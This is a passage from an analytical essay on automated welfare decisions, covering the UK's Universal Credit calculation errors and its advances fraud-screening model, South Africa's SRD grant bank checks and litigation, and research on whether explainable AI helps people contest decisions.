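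Outsiders had no good way to check the cost estimates, because the department does not publish the system's source code. In *You reap what you code* (2023), the Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), a charity that represented three of the women, recommends publishing the code. The women won their case without it, but it might have helped an independent engineer test the claim that a fix meant rebuilding the calculator from scratch.

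The ruling covered employees on monthly salaries who had claimed on or around their payday, possibly 85,000 people. It did not help people with other pay cycles. Someone paid every four weeks gets 13 wages a year, so about once a year two wages fall in the same assessment period. They do not lose an allowance, because every period includes a wage, but their award still drops sharply for a month.

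### A repair that claimants had to request

Three days after the judgment, a minister told MPs that the government would not appeal (House of Commons, *Universal Credit*, 2020). From 16 November 2020, a new regulation allowed the department to move one of two monthly wages to a different assessment period.

DWP's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Universal Credit (Earned Income) Amendment Regulations 2020* (2020) says that less than 1% of people who work and receive Universal Credit are affected. That is hard to reconcile with the figure of 85,000, which would be under 1% only if more than 8.5 million recipients had jobs. The department expected a total of about 6.5 million households to receive the benefit, half of them in work. It may have counted only the people affected in a given month.

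Osborne's *UC and ‘double payment’ of wages* explains that staff would make the correction by hand, and that the department would rely largely on claimants to report the problem when they saw their award notice, before the money arrived. The mother in the example would therefore have a few days at most to notice that £3,200 was wrong and get someone to change it. One of the department's witnesses had objected in court that relying on claimants to report double payments would create scope for fraud.

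The new regulation did not apply to earlier awards, and the department resisted correcting them. In the Upper Tribunal case *JN v SSWP (UC)* (2023), a hospital records assistant had received no Universal Credit for four assessment periods in 2020. The department had made two of those decisions after losing in the Court of Appeal. It argued that the Johnson ruling had no legal effect on awards before the November change, and a lower tribunal agreed. In February 2023 the Upper Tribunal rejected this argument and told the department to decide all four awards again on a lawful basis. She had to appeal and wait about three years for that ruling, whereas Dutch students got their refunds without appealing.

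Publishing the rule did not prevent any of this. From 2013, anyone could in principle have found the fault by checking the regulations against a calendar, but they would have had to consider the claim date, the payday and the bank holidays together. The judges found no evidence that officials had ever told the minister about the problem. The government changed the rule because people who had lost money sued.

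A warning before they claimed could have helped individual claimants more than the regulations did. Woods's sister, whose assessment period began on the 15th, never had the problem. Nobody at the jobcentre told the four women that the date of their claim mattered. Some people could have waited a few days before claiming, although Johnson's old benefits had already stopped and she faced six weeks without a payment. A warning would also have left the rule in place for everyone else.

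### Whether claimants could spot errors

The department's remedy assumed that claimants could find mistakes in their award notices. CPAG argues in *Computer says 'no!'* that they can easily do so only if the department properly explains the basis of its decision. The Barrow Cadbury Trust's *Universal credit claimants left in the dark about their entitlements* reports that many claimants cannot tell what makes up their payment because Universal Credit merges six benefits, and that helpline staff often cannot explain it because they cannot see the calculation.

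One in five of 1,110 Universal Credit cases that advisers had sent to CPAG involved an administrative error likely to produce the wrong payment. The cases are evidence that these errors occur and that people need help to find them, but they are a poor guide to how common errors are in general, since people usually see an adviser because something has gone wrong.

When the department corrects an award, it overwrites the old payment statement in the claimant's online account, as CPAG's *You reap what you code* (2024) describes. The claimant then cannot compare the two decisions, and the account shows a false history of what the department paid her. Checking past decisions is even harder once an award has ended. Computer Weekly's *Charity demands transparency in digital universal credit system* reports that former claimants can get their old online records only through the helpline, a formal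 data request or the papers for a tribunal hearing.

Some errors are hard to see because they are omissions. An adviser told CPAG about carers who receive a separate benefit, carer's allowance. The department deducts the allowance from their Universal Credit, so it knows they receive it, but it does not add the extra amount for carers unless they report that they are carers. A claimant could check every line of her Universal Credit statement and find nothing wrong, and the source code would not help her much. She needs a notice that lists the additions she might qualify for and explains why she is not getting them.

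### The model that screens requests for advances

New claimants who cannot wait for their first payment can ask for an advance, which they later repay. The department paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in 2024–25, and estimates that fraud and error accounted for between £0 and £60 million of that. A machine-learning model scores the requests, and staff review the highest-scoring ones before deciding whether to pay.

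The department trained this model on past claims and fraud referrals and began using it in 2021–22, according to *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*, UKAuthority's account of a National Audit Office report. It has also piloted models for undeclared partners, self-employed earnings, savings and housing costs.

DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (July 2025), describes the safeguards. The employee who reviews a request does not see its score or know that the model selected it, and some of the requests come from a random control group. If the department declines a request, the person can ask again, and their main claim continues. When staff approve a request that the model has flagged, the median delay is one day. That delay is a small harm compared with those of Robodebt or the Dutch childcare scandal, though people who ask for an advance generally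 have bills they cannot pay. The median also leaves out anyone whose honest request the department wrongly declined.

The model is about three times as good as random selection at finding risky requests, and better than Rotterdam's model. Most of the people it flags could still be honest, as in Rotterdam. If 5% of all requests were fraudulent, about 15% of the flagged ones would be.

### The fairness analyses

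For some time the department reported only that its analysis of the model did not present "any immediate concerns", and withheld the results. Public Law Project, a legal charity, complained about this in *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*, then obtained an 11-page analysis under freedom-of-information law. The analysis showed statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. After criticism from parliament's Public Accounts Committee, the department promised to publish such work (Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems, says committee*).

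The July 2025 assessment was more informative. It compared how often the model flagged each group with how often staff then declined the flagged requests, which the department counts as correct referrals. If both rates were higher for a group, the department considered this a good result, since the model seemed to be responding to more fraud in that group. This was the case for people under 35. But the model flagged older claimants more often than people aged 35 to 44 and was right about them less often. The model also flagged foreign nationals more often than British ones, although staff declined the same share of flagged requests in both groups. Elsewhere, however, the assessment describes the model as less often right about foreign nationals. The department said it had minimal concerns about discrimination but would retrain the model.

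The department's definition of a good result is too generous. Suppose the model flags 10% of one group and is right half the time, and flags 20% of another group and is right 60% of the time. The second group passes the department's test because both rates are higher, but the model has wrongly flagged 8% of that group and only 5% of the first. Amsterdam, which tried to equalise this share between groups, would have considered the difference a problem. The department also judges the model by its own employees' decisions, which may be wrong.

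The assessment measured only age among the nine characteristics that British equality law protects. Fewer than 70% of flagged claimants had given usable answers to the department's optional equality questions, so the department had no reliable figures on race, sex or disability. It analysed whether people had reported an illness or claimed as a couple, but warned that neither could be used as a measure of disability or marriage. Britain could ask its national statistics office for totals for each group, as the Dutch did for student grants.

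### The October answer and the November test

In October 2026 an opposition MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many referrals proved correct, and what the rates were by protected characteristic. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), a minister replied that the department does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" and gave none of the figures.

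The answer and the 2025 assessment can both be literally true, because the Advances model sends requests to an employee who decides whether to pay, which is different from opening a fraud investigation. But an MP who read only the answer could easily have concluded that no model was choosing whom to check. The department also had some of the figures, since it had calculated referral and outcome rates by age for 2024–25.

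In November the department told MPs about a limited live test of a model that helps select existing Universal Credit claims for Targeted Case Reviews, which check whether an award is correct. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports the department's statement that staff make all the decisions, and researchers' warnings that the model could disadvantage some claimants. A review is not formally a fraud investigation, so this model also fits the wording of the October answer. The role of staff also matters legally, because the safeguards in Article 22C of Britain's data protection law, the UK GDPR, cover only significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement.

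### Whether disclosure would help fraudsters

The department's top official, Sir Peter Schofield, told MPs that publishing too much about its models could help fraudsters, according to The Stack's *Don't worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs*. The Dutch government made the same argument for keeping SyRI secret. A fraudster who knew that the Advances model flagged, for example, recently opened bank accounts could use an older one. An organised gang could adapt faster than the department could retrain the model, and honest claimants would then face more checks that caught less fraud.

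The strength of this argument depends on what the department would disclose. It is strongest for exact weights and thresholds, because a gang could use them to test invented claims until one passed. A list of variables would reveal less, though some might be easy to fake. Error rates by group would help a fraudster very little. Someone using stolen identities could choose those of 40-year-olds, but the department has already published the age results, so it evidently considers that risk acceptable.

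The argument is very weak for the program that calculates awards. Employers report their employees' wages, so an employee cannot easily cheat by knowing the taper.

Outsiders currently cannot even check whether the Advances model uses nationality as an input. The Independent Monitoring Authority, a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain, looked into this after hearing concerns that machine learning made some groups more likely to have their benefit suspended. The department agreed to discuss classified information with the authority, but the authority could not publish the details (IMA, 2026). Big Brother Watch, a privacy group, says in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* that the department went to court to keep details of the model's data risks secret.

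Confidential inspection largely resolves the worry about fraudsters, and the MPs had offered to receive the fairness results "in confidence if necessary". Inspection would protect claimants better if the inspector could run the model on test cases, publish its conclusions and require changes. For the case-review test, the department could also publish how often the model's selections lead to a corrected award, compared with random reviews and broken down by group. It could count underpayments separately, since a review that finds a missing carer's addition benefits the claimant.

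## South Africa's relief grant: database checks and an appeal that allowed no new evidence

The Social Relief of Distress grant is a monthly payment for South African adults aged 18 to 59 who have almost no income. The government introduced it in May 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, and now pays R370 a month (about US$23) to about 8 million people. Like Universal Credit, the grant depends on how much money a person receives in a single month, but the figures come from the applicant's bank.

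Automatic checks led officials to refuse people who qualified. From August 2021, applicants who appealed could not submit new evidence, so even a woman who knew which deposit had led to her refusal might be unable to explain it.

### Online applications and automatic checks

The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) runs the grant. The fullest account of its methods is a High Court ruling by Judge Leonard Twala, *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025). An applicant fills in an online form about her finances. SASSA then looks for her name in government databases, including those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid, because an entry may mean she has other support. It also asks her bank whether she received more than R624 that month. If the two checks conflict, SASSA goes by the bank's answer.

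SASSA repeats the bank check every month, according to Damons's *South Africa* (2026), a news report on a later hearing. Minutes from the Western Cape Provincial Parliament (2022) record one more step, a fraud risk score that SASSA produced with outside partners.

In April 2022 new regulations made the online form the only way to apply and cut the income limit from R595 to R350. Black Sash, a civil society organisation, challenged the cut, and the government settled by raising the limit to R624, which was the official food poverty line at the time. That line has since risen to R855, but the limit has not changed.

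### How a loan can lead to a refusal

The bank check adds up deposits without considering what they were for. Suppose a woman earns R200 in a month from washing clothes and borrows R500 from her brother. Her deposits come to:

$$200 + 500 = 700 > 624$$

SASSA refuses her the R370 for that month. Borrowing R500 leaves her with only R130 more, and she still has to repay the full R500.

Now suppose she borrows nothing, but her cousin, who has no bank account, has R900 in wages paid into hers. She withdraws the money and hands it over. She has R200 to live on, but her deposits total R1,100. The groups that later sued also complained that the check counted transfers within a household twice. If a husband earns R650 and sends it all to his wife, that R650 can disqualify them both, although they have only R325 each.

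An official could have quickly found out what these deposits were by asking. *Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights* (Kamolane-Kgadima and Matizirofa, 2026) similarly argues that the checks cannot capture informal livelihoods without human review.

### What the tribunal could consider

Refused applicants had 90 days to appeal online to the Independent Tribunal, whose members the social development minister appoints. The regulations barred them from submitting "any evidence or information" that they had not given SASSA when they applied, but the application form had only let them answer its questions. So the woman with the loan could not send a letter from her brother at either stage. The government conceded in court that the appeal was too narrow.

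It is less clear whether the tribunal did anything more than repeat the original check. Twala wrote that SASSA relied on the information in the application throughout the appeal. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports the government's description that the tribunal verifies the information from the databases and that a refused applicant can have a wrong entry corrected.

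So the second check could produce a different result if the data had changed. For example, a former student might persuade the student-aid agency to remove her name before the tribunal checked again. Twala thought it absurd to expect applicants to keep the government's databases up to date. Updating the data would not help the woman with the loan, because her bank record is already accurate.

The tribunal's rules for other grants are different. The *Regulations relating to the Lodging and Consideration of Applications for Reconsideration*, reproduced on acts.co.za, require it to make sure that a file contains the relevant supporting documents.

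The two sides dispute how well SASSA explained its refusals. Its officials said in 2022 that they declined applications "with reasons", and that people could check their application status online, on WhatsApp or by phone. The Global Center on AI Governance, which joined the later appeal as a friend of the court, argued that a bare online rejection was inadequate and that each person needed intelligible reasons specific to her case. Better reasons could have shown an applicant which database entry to correct. But even if SASSA had pointed to the R500 on her bank statement, she could not have proved that it was a loan, because its appeal process allowed no new evidence.

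### Applications, refusals and appeals

The first three rows of this table come from the judgment. The last row uses the approximate figures that Damons reports from the August 2026 hearing.

| Month | Applicants | Approved | Not approved | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | 15.8 million | 10.9 million | 4.9 million | 69% |
| April 2022 | 8.1 million | 5.6 million | 2.5 million | 69% |
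| March 2023 | 14 million | 8.3 million | 5.7 million | 59% |
| August 2026 | 15 million | 8.5 million | 6.5 million | 57% |

The number of approvals almost halved when the new regulations took effect in April 2022 because fewer people applied. The share of applicants approved stayed the same. Twala attributes the drop to the stricter criteria, but the figures do not distinguish people put off by the lower income limit from people who could not get online.

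The judgment also says that more than 16 million people benefited from the grant in its early stages, and Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) repeats the figure. This appears to be a mistake, because an official reply published by the Parliament of South Africa gives just under 10 million applications in the first year and at most 6.14 million approvals in any month. Sixteen million is close to the number of people who applied in March 2022.

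According to another ministerial reply, on the People's Assembly website, there were 3,595,147 appeals for April to July 2022, although the monthly figures add up to 27,159 fewer. April alone had 1,165,369, equal to nearly half of that month's refusals, so many South Africans evidently knew about the appeal and managed to use it. In Michigan, by contrast, only about 7% of fraud findings went through an appeal.

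They then had to wait. By the time of the reply, the tribunal had decided only the 516,442 appeals for June and was still working on those for April and May, as Sowetan's *Sassa paid R34m to refugees and R63m to asylum seekers* (2022) reported that December.

Neither the reply nor the judgment includes the number of successful appeals. The only recent figure comes from Jason Brickhill, counsel for the groups that sued, who told the appeal court that people lodge a million appeals a month and lose 99% of them. Governments lost most of the appeals over Robodebt debts and Michigan's fraud findings, where reviewers could look at evidence.

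A low success rate could mean that most refusals were correct, since appealing online is easy and many people with weak cases may try it. The Citizen quotes John Mokoele, the department's director of appeals, who said appealing "may not yield positive results" because the department was carrying out appropriate checks. But a tribunal that only rechecks the same records would also reject nearly everyone. Even if only one appeal in ten had merit, a 99% refusal rate would mean the tribunal was turning down at least 90,000 justified appeals a month.

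The best-known estimate of wrongful refusals comes from an October 2021 report, which the judgment attributes to the Southern African Labour and Development Research Unit and a National Treasury team. It put the false rejection rate at 35%, or 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people. The researchers inferred this from how often people move in and out of work and from the age of the employment data, which was one to two years old. The figure is only a rough guide because they did not review a sample of refused applications and the report is older than the current rules.

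### Wrongful exclusion as a harm

Robodebt's victims received a bill, so they at least knew that the government had made a claim they could dispute. Someone wrongly refused the relief grant receives no bill, but loses R370 a month, about 43% of what the government says a person needs for food alone. The official figures don't distinguish people SASSA wrongly refused from those it rightly refused, and they leave out people without phones who never managed to apply.

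Wrongful refusals also save the government money immediately. If the 2021 estimate was right, 4.5 million people were each missing R350 a month, or about R19 billion a year in total. The Treasury cut the grant's budget from R44 billion to R36 billion for 2023/24 after approvals had fallen. A department under pressure to spend less therefore has little reason to look for these errors.

Both sides accepted in court that between 10% and 15% of successful applicants went unpaid each month. SASSA blamed early problems with the system and people who had not supplied correct bank details or phone numbers.

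### The High Court's ruling

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and #PayTheGrants, which organises working-class communities, sued in July 2023. *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister for Social Development*, a summary by their lawyers at SERI, says that they and other groups had been raising the problems with the government for two years. The Institute for Economic Justice says that 79 grant applicants gave sworn statements.

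On 23 January 2025 Twala ruled for them on almost every point:

| Part of the system | Ruling |
|---|---|
| Online-only application | Unconstitutional; people may also apply at SASSA offices |
| Meaning of "income" | Only regular money from work, business or investments |
| Meaning of "financial support" | Only other regular money that benefits the recipient and that she has a legal right to receive |
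| Database and bank checks | Unconstitutional |
| Ban on new evidence in appeals | Unconstitutional |
| Stopping payments if the budget runs out | Unconstitutional |
| Failure to pay approved applicants | Unlawful; SASSA must produce a plan within four months |
| Grant of R370 and income limit of R624 | Unconstitutional; the minister must plan increases within four months |

He accepted that a grant on this scale needs safeguards against fraud, and he allowed SASSA to keep asking applicants about gifts and other help. But he found that the government had used the checks to reduce the number of recipients and save money. Both sides agreed that the databases were unreliable, and SASSA had called the bank check a "blunt instrument" in its reports.

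The judge repaired the appeal by striking out "not" from the regulation, which had said that an applicant "may not" submit new evidence. Without the new definition of income, this change would not have helped the woman with the loan, because a letter proving that the R500 was a loan would have been irrelevant as long as the government treated every deposit as income. The order did not award back payments to people whom the checks had wrongly excluded.

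### The government's defence and its appeal

The Treasury argued that bank records were the most reliable evidence of a person's means, and that without them SASSA would pay people who did not need help. It estimated that excluding loans and gifts from the calculation would raise the cost by up to R60 billion a year, a figure Twala considered speculative.

The Treasury has a point about gifts. Under the court's definitions, a man whose brother sends him R5,000 every month has neither income nor financial support, because he has no legal right to the money. A narrower definition could count regular gifts but exclude loans and money held for someone else. SASSA would still have to let people show what kind of payment they had received.

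Twala himself gave the government permission to appeal in March 2025. According to *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2025), he thought the case was complex and serious enough to warrant a hearing in the higher court. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard it on 25 August 2026.

There the Treasury put the cost of the wider changes at R93 billion to R139 billion a year, according to Damons, though Roberts gives the upper figure as R109 billion. Counsel for SASSA admitted that outdated data could wrongly exclude people but said they could appeal. He warned that replacing the automatic process with a human one for 15 million people would cause "administrative paralysis". One judge asked why people who could not afford a phone could not get help at a SASSA office. The Treasury's counsel mentioned self-help kiosks, which according to Brickhill were available at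 only some offices.

Having officials review only the appeals would take much less work. If an official spent ten minutes on each of a million appeals a month, that would take about 167,000 hours, or roughly 1,000 full-time employees. This is a serious expense, and it could grow if more people appealed once they could submit new evidence. Some would also forge letters about loans. But the government could meet much of the objection to the appeal while still processing the original applications automatically.

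Damons (2026) reports in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that the court had still not ruled by 25 November 2026. The government has extended the grant to March 2028 and is waiting for the judgment before it finalises a permanent replacement. In June, the Institute for Economic Justice, in *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (2026), accused the Treasury of pressing SASSA to introduce similar checks for children's, disability and old-age grants while the appeal was pending.

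### Whether disclosure would have prevented the refusals

Disclosing the model would have added very little. The bank check computes a sum and compares it with R624, and anyone could read the ban on new evidence in the regulations. Advocates understood both and complained about them for years. The fraud risk score is a possible exception, because the judgment does not describe how it worked, but none of the faults the court identified depended on it.

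The grant fails the third question of the prevention test for the people it affected most directly. Even an applicant who fully understood her refusal could not act on that knowledge, so this is the clearest case here of an explanation without a way to contest the decision. Advocacy groups could act by suing, and they won an order that would help everyone, but almost two years later the government had not carried it out.

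Publishing the results of appeals and of a manual check of a random sample of refusals might have given the groups a stronger case sooner. That alone probably would not have persuaded the government to change course. A Treasury team had endorsed the 35% estimate in October 2021, but six months later the government introduced stricter rules.

If the appeal had allowed evidence from the start, the former student could have sent proof that her funding had ended. The woman who received her cousin's wages would also have needed a sensible definition of income. SASSA checks accounts every month, so even then she might have had to prove the same thing each time the wages arrived, unless SASSA applied her successful appeal to later months.

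## What an explanation of a model can do for a person who disputes a decision

The South African woman with the R500 loan could follow the calculation that lost her the grant, because it was a simple sum. The field of explainable AI builds tools to describe how models much more complicated than that reach their outputs, and many of its researchers hope that better explanations will help people challenge decisions. Several papers from 2026 examine that hope, and mostly conclude that a person can learn from an explanation which facts counted against her, but usually needs other evidence to get the decision reversed.

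### A claimant with a score of 0.75

Suppose an agency gives every benefit claim a risk score, meant as the probability that the claim contains a serious error. Each claim starts at 0.20. The model adds 0.30 if the claimant returned a form late, and 0.25 if the income she reported does not match an employer's record. A score above 0.60 triggers an investigation. One claimant's score is:

$$0.20 + 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.75$$

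*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes three decisions that people easily confuse in a case like this.

The correct decision on her claim is $d^* = y$, where $y$ is 1 if the claim actually contains a serious error and 0 if it does not. The agency uses a model because it cannot see $y$.

The decision that the features warrant (the "epistemically correct" one, in the paper's terms) depends on what her true circumstances $x$ say about the risk. It is to investigate if

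$$P(y = 1 \mid x) > 0.60$$

A decision to investigate someone can be wrong even when the agency has grounds for it. If two-thirds of people with late forms and mismatched incomes have made serious errors, the agency has reason to investigate all of them, including the third who have not.

The actual decision uses the model's estimate $\hat{p}$ and the agency's record $\tilde{x}$, either of which may be wrong. The agency investigates if

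$$\hat{p}(\tilde{x}) > 0.60$$

A claimant can therefore object that she made no error, that her circumstances do not justify the suspicion, or both. Freiesleben and colleagues ask which kinds of information would support those objections.

### What explanation methods can establish

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change in the inputs that would have led to a different result. This claimant might learn that if she had returned the form on time, she would have scored 0.45 and avoided the investigation. The explanation is accurate, but it doesn't identify a mistake in her data, because she did return the form late.

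LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations, makes many slightly altered copies of a case, runs them through the model, and fits a weighted sum to the results. This sum only approximates a complicated model. The model here is already a sum, so LIME would return roughly the same 0.30 and 0.25.

Anchors looks for a set of conditions that nearly always produces the same result in similar cases. For the claimant, it would report that a late form and an income mismatch together lead to an investigation.

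All three explanations are accurate, but the claimant cannot learn from any of them that the mismatch belongs to another woman with the same name.

Advocates of explanation methods have a more ambitious use in mind, which is to compare the explanation with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues demonstrate it with a model they trained on German credit data. The model rejected an applicant who wanted to borrow 1,344, but would have accepted the same person for 1,382. LIME agreed that asking for more money helped. Most people would expect the opposite, so the model looks wrong. (It was a poor model. It classified 68% of the test cases correctly, when accepting everyone would have got about 70% right.)

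Even so, the applicant has not shown that the model was wrong about her. The paper illustrates this with an artificial lender. Each applicant has a number $x$ between 0 and 1, which is their true chance of repaying, and the lender should accept anyone above 0.5. Its faulty model doubles the number for applicants below 0.5. The lender therefore rejects an applicant at 0.20, who gets 0.40, but accepts a very similar applicant at 0.26, who gets 0.52. The rejected applicant may well complain that the lender treated two similar people differently, but its mistake was accepting the other applicant, because it should have rejected both.

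A counterfactual that clashes with a sound intuition thus proves that the model made a wrong decision about somebody similar. Anchors can prove this too. LIME proves less, because it can reveal a wrong estimate even where every decision is right. An agency could accept all of this and still keep its decision, because nearly all models make errors somewhere.

The proofs cover these three methods, each paired with one kind of intuition. Freiesleben and colleagues expect, but have not shown, that the conclusion would also hold for newer techniques, including those that study the inner workings of neural networks.

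### Evidence that should reverse a decision

The paper identifies three kinds of evidence that should lead an agency to change its mind by its own standards.

The first is disagreement between equally good models. Developers make many arbitrary choices when they train a model, such as the random numbers that start the process. With other choices they would have got a model that was just as accurate overall but scored some people differently. Suppose the agency trains 100 such models and 60 of them would flag the claimant. If her circumstances do warrant an investigation, 40 of the models are wrong about her, and if they do not, 60 are. In general,

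$$P(\text{wrong about her}) \geq \min(\text{share that flag her},\ \text{share that do not})$$

so a model drawn from this group has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about her. The result assumes that her data are correct and that the agency has no good reason to prefer the model it chose. How high the figure has to be before the agency should drop the case is a matter of judgement. The method is also irrelevant to a rule such as Robodebt's division by 26, which nobody trained.

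Wrong input data are more decisive. If the claimant can prove that the mismatch belongs to someone else, her score becomes:

$$0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50$$

That is below the threshold, and the agency can hardly object without questioning its own model. She can't correct anything else, because the form really was late. She needs to see the record, including the employer's name, to find the error. Freiesleben and colleagues also want people to be able to run a limited number of altered inputs through the model to check whether a correction would change the result.

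The remaining kind is a relevant fact that the model never considered. Perhaps the claimant returned the form late because she was in hospital. The model has no field for that, so she would still score 0.75, and an official would have to decide how much the hospital stay matters. The paper proves that an ideal model with more information makes no more mistakes on average than an ideal model with less, which is a good reason to hear her out, but she would still have to persuade the official. South Africa's ban on new evidence excluded this kind of fact, since no database recorded that a deposit was a loan.

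Each of these costs money, because the agency has to train extra models, open its records and pay people to read letters. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that if a decision-maker cannot afford to support challenges, perhaps it should not automate the decision.

The framework is designed to hold agencies to their own principles, because people settle most disputes by negotiation and not in court. This is a serious limitation in benefit scandals. The Dutch mother with a €100 gap in her payments had no wrong data to correct and no overlooked fact to add. The decision to reclaim €10,000 was right by the tax administration's standards, so she needed a way to challenge those standards. The framework also depends on both sides wanting accurate decisions, and it does not address what happens when one side doesn't. An agency that has promised savings, or keeps the penalties it imposes, may not want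 to find its mistakes.

### Where a counterfactual is enough

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, are a little more hopeful about explanations, partly because they ask only for enough evidence to justify a review, which is less than it would take to justify overturning the decision. To get a review, a person has to show a serious possibility of error.

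Counterfactuals can meet this standard when the complaint is discrimination. If a rejected job applicant learns that he would have got an interview had he been white and otherwise the same, he does not have to explain the rest of the model. The journalists who examined Rotterdam's model did something similar when they changed one characteristic for everyone in the data. If a welfare recipient could show that good Dutch would have kept her off the city's list, she would have had a strong case for a review, however little she understood of the model's 500 decision trees. Freiesleben and colleagues left discrimination out of their analysis, so the two papers do not really conflict here.

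It is hard to get the right counterfactual. Many are true of any one case, and an agency that expects a dispute has a reason to offer one that doesn't hurt its position. Checking them all means changing characteristics in combination as well as singly, because a model may treat white women and black men fairly but not black women. The number of combinations grows quickly, from three with two characteristics to 31 with five.

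Huang and Grote consider counterfactuals a poor tool for finding errors in the data. In their example, a bank refuses a woman a mortgage because its records overstate her debts. She might spot the error if the bank told her what level of debt it would have accepted, but the explanation might just as easily be about her savings. Showing her the record and asking whether it is correct takes less effort and is far more reliable.

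They propose letting people choose several queries to run on the model, with a caseworker's help, because a layperson may not know which of her circumstances matter. The number of queries has to be limited to protect other people's data. Stewart proposes a similar right to run up to 50 queries on the version of the model that made the decision, if the person requests them within 30 days of the decision. For fraud detection, only a licensed representative could run the queries, so that fraudsters could not use them to avoid detection.

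The claimant who scored 0.75 would learn from such queries that her score would have been 0.45 if her form had been on time and 0.50 if her income had matched. She would then know that the mismatch was worth a day of phone calls to a company she had never heard of. She would learn the same thing from a good explanation, which would help her decide what to dispute, but the evidence would still have to come from the employer.

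### Five failures and 168 legal cases

Stewart sorts the obstacles to challenging a decision into five types, each with its own remedy. The cases in earlier sections include an example of each type of obstacle.

| Failure | Remedy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The person does not know why the agency decided as it did | Explanation | Rotterdam recipients could not tell whether the model had flagged them |
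| She has an explanation but cannot check it | Access to evidence | Idaho participants could not copy the booklet that held their scores |
| She has evidence but nowhere to take it | A right of appeal | Michigan claimants learned of fraud findings after the deadline |
| She can appeal, but nothing defines what she must show | Published standards | Idaho never defined "health and safety" |
| She wins and nothing changes | Compulsory correction | Michigan resumed collecting from a woman whom judges had cleared |

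Stewart then tested whether people with access to evidence succeeded more often. The 168 cases date from 2012 to 2025 and include lawsuits, regulators' actions and formal complaints. A case counted as a success if it led to a judgment for the people affected, a court order, a formal finding by a regulator, or a settlement of at least $50,000. Of the 120 cases that had ended, people with access to evidence succeeded in 93% of 109, and those without succeeded in one of 11 (9%). In the one success without access, California reversed mass lockouts from unemployment benefits after a public outcry and pressure from legislators.

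The quality of the explanation made almost no difference to whether people succeeded. Among people with access to evidence, the success rate was 94% both for those who had received a detailed explanation and for those who had received none. All four cases with a detailed explanation but no access to evidence failed.

Four cases are very few, and the larger comparison also has problems. A single researcher coded the cases, then recoded 50 of them two weeks later and gave the same answer on access 94% of the time. The coding was therefore consistent, but another researcher might have coded the cases differently. The number of resolved cases without access is also 11 in one of the paper's tables, 13 in another, and apparently 14 in its list of cases. Only one of these cases succeeded, so the success rate is between 7% and 9% whichever total is correct.

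The rule for borderline cases is a bigger concern. Stewart recorded partial access if the people bringing the case could make specific, testable claims about the system, and no access if their claims stayed general. Specific claims are more likely to win regardless of access, so the rule itself may have produced part of the result. Several of the codes are also doubtful. SyRI counts as a case with full access, although the judges never saw the model. Robodebt counts as a success with full access, but the royal commission got that access years after the government had stopped averaging.

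Selection may account for much of the rest. Lawyers turn down some cases, people drop others when the evidence shows nothing wrong, and judges may be more willing to order disclosure when a claim looks strong. Stewart acknowledges all this and makes no causal claim. The study can't be used to estimate how many of the people who lost would have won with better access. Its conclusions about the limits of explanations still match those of the two theoretical papers.

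### Who can use an interpretable model

A claimant already under investigation is probably the person least able to benefit from interpretability. Developers, auditors and caseworkers have more skill and time, and some of them can act before anyone is harmed.

A developer who sees that the invented model adds 0.30 for a late form can ask whether late forms predict errors or mostly reflect illness and disorganisation. If she removes the item, every later claimant benefits without having to appeal. Such an inspection could have caught Arkansas's mishandling of diabetes before launch. In terms of the prevention test, the developer has the power to act and her action changes the system for everyone, which is rarely true of a claimant.

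Huang and Grote also assign this work to experts, who should establish that a model is reliable before anyone uses it and keep monitoring it afterwards. They cite other researchers who regard explanation methods as a sanity check and think that cleaning the data and testing for unfamiliar cases are often more efficient ways to find faults.

A useful explanation gives caseworkers something they can check. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates two ways of finding mistakes in American food benefits before the state pays out. In one, a statistical model ranks cases by risk and staff search the riskiest for errors. In the other, a language model reads the file and flags a specific discrepancy, such as a wage that differs from the payslip. Reviewing by risk score alone cost about seven times as much as combining the scores with the flags.

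That ratio comes from a simulation whose assumptions favour the flags. Chohlas-Wood assumed that the AI would flag 80% of the errors visible in the file, that 80% of its flags would be right, and that checking a flag would take five minutes. Searching one part of a case without a flag would take ten minutes and succeed half the time. The advantage persisted under a wide range of other assumptions, but nobody has shown that current systems reach this accuracy on real files. The advantage is still plausible, because an official or a claimant can check the documents if a flag states that the payslip shows $1,200 and the file shows $2,100, whereas a score of 0.75 doesn't tell them what to check.

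### How far lessons from hand-written rules apply to learned models

Most of the benefit scandals involved rules that people had written and that could be interpreted without special tools. Somebody had usually warned about the rule in a memo, a ruling or an email.

A learned model may contain a harmful pattern that nobody chose. Rotterdam's model gave young people higher scores after training on data that contained far too few of them, though no official had written a policy of suspecting them. A lawyer searching the city's files would find no memo about it. Detecting such a pattern requires someone to examine the model, the training data or the results, so Robodebt does not show that interpretability has little to offer.

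Examining a system's results is often enough to find a fault. Amsterdam's model was readable, but the city learned how it treated different groups only by counting wrongful flags. However, results are available only after people have gone through the system, and group totals can miss a fault that affects a few hundred people with an unusual condition, so interpretability is most valuable before launch and for rare cases. It also helps explain why a bad result occurred, which developers need to know to fix the system.

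Wrong records, appeals that allow no evidence, and a burden of proof on the claimant do the same damage with either kind of model, because they lie outside the model. The older cases are a good guide to these problems.

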